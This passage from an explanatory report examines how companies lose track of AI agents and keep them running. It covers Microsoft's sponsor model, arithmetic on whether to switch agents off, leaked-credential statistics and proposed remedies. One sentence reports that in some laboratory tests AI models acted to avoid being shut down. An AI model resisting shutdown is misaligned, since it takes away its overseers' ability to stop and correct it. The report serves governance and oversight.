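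That person may leave, just as the marketing manager who requested a server may leave. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, describes employees who build and run AI tools for a whole organization, and warns that nobody else may understand the tools once those employees leave. A company may also have many agents to hand over. According to Simform, Microsoft had nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies two months after it launched its management service, Agent 365. That is an average of between 400 and 4,000 agents per company, although many may be drafts that nobody used.

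Finding the person responsible for an abandoned agent is harder when the operator doesn't belong to an organization, because no personnel department reports that the operator has left and no manager inherits the agent. Shambaugh had to appeal to the public to find whoever was running MJ Rathbun. Such an agent may eventually stop when the operator's card expires and the company that provides the language model cuts off access.

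*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which even that might not work. The agents run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, and have digital wallets funded by their owners. The paper notes that logging, oversight and legal liability all depend on the human who set the agent up, and considers what happens if that person dies, loses the keys to the wallet or abandons the agent. It presents a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that lets people inherit such agents through wills and probate written in code. The paper is deliberately speculative, so it isn't evidence that many ownerless agents of this kind exist.

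### What might break

People may rely on an agent's work without knowing that an agent does it. In Help Net Security's example, an agent keeps a customer's record up to date, and a separate system reads the record every Monday to prepare renewal quotes. If somebody deletes the agent, the renewal system keeps running and weeks later sends a quote based on old data.

A scream test may miss this kind of dependency. Switching off a server usually causes errors in the programs that need it, and their users complain. Here nothing fails and the quote looks normal, so the first complaint may come from a customer. An agent that only adds or updates information may therefore need a longer test than a server, and somebody should check the records it maintained as well as wait for complaints.

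Shared credentials cause a different problem. Help Net Security describes an agent that uses the same access token as two other automated programs. Cancelling the token stops all three, but switching off only the agent leaves the token valid for anyone who obtains a copy. To avoid both problems, the administrator has to know that the other two programs exist and give them new credentials before cancelling the token. This may be a common problem, since many organizations let agents use shared accounts.

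Fear of causing an outage is also a reason to leave AI agents running. An opinion column in SC Media warns that shutting down every agent a departing employee made may stop one that supports a critical process, but that leaving unknown agents on creates a security risk. Microsoft similarly warns that disabling all of an organization's agents at once could break existing agents and Microsoft's own products, and could push teams towards types of account that are harder to monitor.

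Disabling one agent is much easier than switching off a server. An administrator can select the agent and click a button to stop it from signing in through Microsoft's service, then restore its access the same way. Unlike a server, a disabled agent takes up no rack space and doesn't wear out. Barclays found that people approved more removals once they could undo them, so easy pausing should make people less reluctant to stop agents.

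But *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), another summary of Microsoft's documentation, reports that sponsors who disable an agent need an owner or administrator to re-enable it. Owners are optional, according to Simform, so a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake may have to go to the IT department. That could make a cautious sponsor hesitate.

Pausing an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already started. Help Net Security recommends finding the agent's unfinished work before shutdown and sorting it by whether staff can undo it, which is easy for a half-written draft and hard for a payment already in process. In some laboratory tests, AI models have also acted to avoid being shut down, which unused servers don't do.

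Finally, pausing an agent does not remove it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from permanently removing its identity and access rights. If an agent has lost only its session, it may still be registered, and other systems may still trust it. Help Net Security suggests recording when staff disabled the identity and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after staff disabled the identity, something is still using the agent's access.

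### Bills and complaints

Companies usually pay for language models by the amount of text they process, so an agent that keeps working adds to the bill. A finance manager might ask about a charge that nobody can explain, but would rarely ask about the electricity for one server. But cloud customers also get regular bills for unused machines, and many of those machines stay on. A bill is most likely to prompt action when it is large, or when it lists the agent separately instead of including the agent's cost in an account that 30 people share.

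A dormant agent processes no text, so it produces no such bill. Removing it may not reduce the cost of managing agents either. Simform reports that Agent 365 costs $15 a month for each user, however many agents the company has. *Control 3.6*, part of a set of rules written for financial firms that use Microsoft's tools, mentions wasted spending only briefly and is mostly about supervision and security.

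Simform points to a limit that could force a clean-up. Every agent identity in Copilot Studio counts towards the maximum number of records in a company's directory, which is 50,000 by default and 300,000 with a verified domain. Once the directory is 95% full, staff can't create new agents. A nearly full directory, like a full data centre, would give people who want something new a reason to remove something old. However, a company with 1,200 employees would need tens of thousands of agents to reach even the lower limit.

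Visible harm is much more likely than cost to prompt a company to switch something off. People complained about the agent MJ Rathbun, but nobody is likely to complain about an unused server. The harm also changes what the company gains by switching the agent off.

### The switch-off rule with harm added

For servers, the limit was S / (S + L), where S is the saving and L is the cost of a mistake. With a saving of $3,000 and a mistake costing $100,000, the limit was about 3%.

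Suppose an abandoned agent left running would do $50,000 of harm on average, perhaps because it has a 1% chance of leaking data at a cost of $5 million. S becomes $53,000, and the limit rises to 53,000 / 153,000, or about 35%. The table also shows a smaller expected harm, which might suit a dormant agent whose credentials still work.

| Expected harm from leaving the agent on | Limit if a mistake costs $100,000 | Limit if staff can quickly resume the agent and a mistake costs $2,000 |
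|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 60% |
| $5,000 | 7% | 80% |
| $50,000 | 35% | 96% |

Suppose that switching off an agent the company still needs costs $100,000. Adding $50,000 of expected harm from leaving an agent on then makes it worth switching off any agent with a 3% to 35% chance of being needed, which the company would otherwise leave on. At a 24% chance, as for the flagged servers in the earlier example, the company should switch the agents off if it expects each to do more than about $29,000 of harm. If it expects only $5,000 of harm from each, it should leave them on or pay somebody to investigate.

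This calculation counts the harm only if nobody needs the agent. But an agent can be useful to one person and harmful to another, and switching it off then prevents the harm even if the shutdown is a mistake. The company gains $53,000 if nobody needs the agent, and loses $50,000 instead of $100,000 if somebody does. The limit becomes 53,000 / 103,000, or about 51%. If a mistake costs only $2,000, the company should stop the agent even if it is certain that somebody uses it, at least until staff fix whatever makes it harmful.

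The $50,000 of harm may not affect the employee's decision. If it falls on customers or another department, and nobody would blame the employee for having left the agent on, the employee's own limit is still 2.4%, as in the earlier example.

The limit rises only if the employee can also be blamed for leaving the agent on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that colleagues would later blame the employee for doing nothing, and that this would be as bad as the $2,000 of blame for an outage. Switching off an unneeded agent is then worth $250 to the employee instead of $50, and the limit becomes 250 / 2,250, or about 11%. If blame were certain, the limit would be about 51%. An employee who faces only a 10% chance of blame will therefore still leave on an agent with a 24% chance of being needed, even though the company would want it off.

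So the extra harm matters most when people can see it and trace it to whoever could have stopped it. They could do both at OpenAI, but not with MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous.

### Credentials that stay valid after a leak

Leaked credentials are the closest measured parallel to harmful agents that people leave running. They are also dangerous to leave active, and people hesitate to cancel them in case something stops working.

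The security company GitGuardian scans code published on GitHub for passwords, keys and access tokens, and emails anyone who has published one. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that the company sent 2.5 million of these emails in 2025. The company also retests credentials it found earlier. Of those it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026.

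| Year GitGuardian found the credential | Share still valid when retested |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Figures on GitGuardian's website suggest that people who cancel a leaked credential mostly do so early. About 23% of the credentials found in 2025 had stopped working by the retest, compared with only 36% of those found in 2022, which had been known about for three years longer. Between the two retests, about one in 12 of the remaining 2022 credentials stopped working. At that pace, half of the rest would still work eight years from now. If agents follow the same pattern, an agent that staff notice but don't soon stop could keep running for a very long time.

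GitGuardian says credentials stay active because they are hard to replace. Staff may have copied a credential into several programs, build systems and settings files, and shared it with other teams and suppliers. Cancelling it before updating every copy would break whatever still uses it, so many teams choose to "do nothing". In its press release, the company puts most of the blame on security teams that lack a repeatable process for replacing credentials. These explanations again involve fear and missing records, along with the effort required, but they are GitGuardian's interpretation. It measured which credentials still worked and didn't survey the people who left them active.

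GitGuardian sells software for managing credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its totals may include many hobby projects, whose owners have little to lose, and it estimates that about 10% of valid credentials give access to nothing important. The email may also have gone to an address that nobody reads. The 64% figure is therefore good evidence that leaked credentials stay valid for years, but weaker evidence that people knowingly leave them active.

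Leaked credentials are also an imperfect parallel for abandoned agents because somebody often still needs the credential, so staff have to replace it. Staff can just disable an agent that nobody needs, unless it shares its credentials with other software. But a credential on a public website is an obvious danger, and an abandoned agent whose credentials haven't leaked will probably seem less urgent.

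A smaller GitGuardian study shows that a security risk can be removed without the owner's cooperation when somebody else has the power to act. With Google, the company compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of the certificates that let a browser check that a website is genuine. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations whose certificates were at risk, and fewer than 10% replied. GitGuardian then told the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and all the affected keys and certificates were revoked. GitHub has similar power over an agent that uses its site.

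The two problems can also combine. GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked credentials in public workspaces for OpenClaw, the tool that ran MJ Rathbun. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documents. If the person who set up such an agent has stopped paying attention, an email warning them about the leak may go unread.

### What companies propose to do about agents

Naming a sponsor for each agent makes it easier to blame somebody for leaving it on. In the employee's calculation, this can raise the limit from 2.4% to 11% or more. Naming a sponsor works only while that person knows about the agent and expects somebody to ask about it.

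A departure can break that link even when the software is designed to replace the sponsor. Microsoft's general guide states that sponsorship passes automatically to the departing sponsor's manager. But another Microsoft page lists the transfer as a task that an administrator adds to a workflow, and Microsoft's reference page states that the departing person must have a manager on record. Simform gives the example of a finance manager who builds an agent in March and leaves in September. If nobody has set up the workflow, or if she has no manager on record because hers has already left, the agent keeps running in her name.

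Even a successful transfer of sponsorship may not help much. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that, without notifications, the agent passes to a manager who doesn't know about it, and the agent keeps all its permissions. If three of a manager's 20 staff leave in a year, and each had made ten agents, the manager inherits 30 agents. All 30 have a sponsor on record, so a report on agents without sponsors would not list them.

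Microsoft also lets a group act as sponsor, so an agent still has a sponsor if one member leaves. But if 12 people share the job, each may assume that another is checking.

With expiry dates, an agent loses its access unless someone acts to keep it. Its sponsor gets a notice before the access runs out and can either request an extension, which needs fresh approval, or let the access lapse. This would stop the agent that emails a departed manager, even though that agent never looks idle, as long as nobody renews it out of habit. But it would also stop the agent that updates customer records if its sponsor didn't know about the renewal system. Expiry also affects only the access that the company granted with an end date, so a shared token could remain valid.

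Short-lived credentials, which Help Net Security recommends, reduce the damage if somebody steals one, but they don't retire an abandoned agent on their own. If the company's software issues a new credential whenever the agent requests one, the agent can keep renewing its access indefinitely.

Regular reviews would also cover agents that are still active. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that organizations could require sponsors to confirm that their agents were still needed, but had to run these reviews by hand (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has since documented a trial version of automatic policies that ask for periodic confirmation, require a minimum number of sponsors and act if nobody responds. But a sponsor, like a server's owner, can confirm that an agent is needed without checking.

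*Control 3.6* is stricter. It counts an agent as orphaned if it has no owner, its owner or maker has left, its software environment has been deleted, or it has been inactive for too long. If an agent used across the company or by customers has no owner, staff have seven days to find one. A director and the compliance team must approve archiving or deleting such an agent, so the approval queues that slowed server removals could return. But the software suspends the agent if nobody resolves the case in time, so a slow approver no longer keeps it running. Nobody has published results from firms that follow these rules.

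All these remedies depend on the company knowing that the agent exists, and most organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's larger survey had found agents they hadn't known about. The remedies don't cover agents run by private operators. A law requiring every agent to have a human owner might cover them, but *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that somebody could register an invented person as the owner, leaving nobody to answer complaints.
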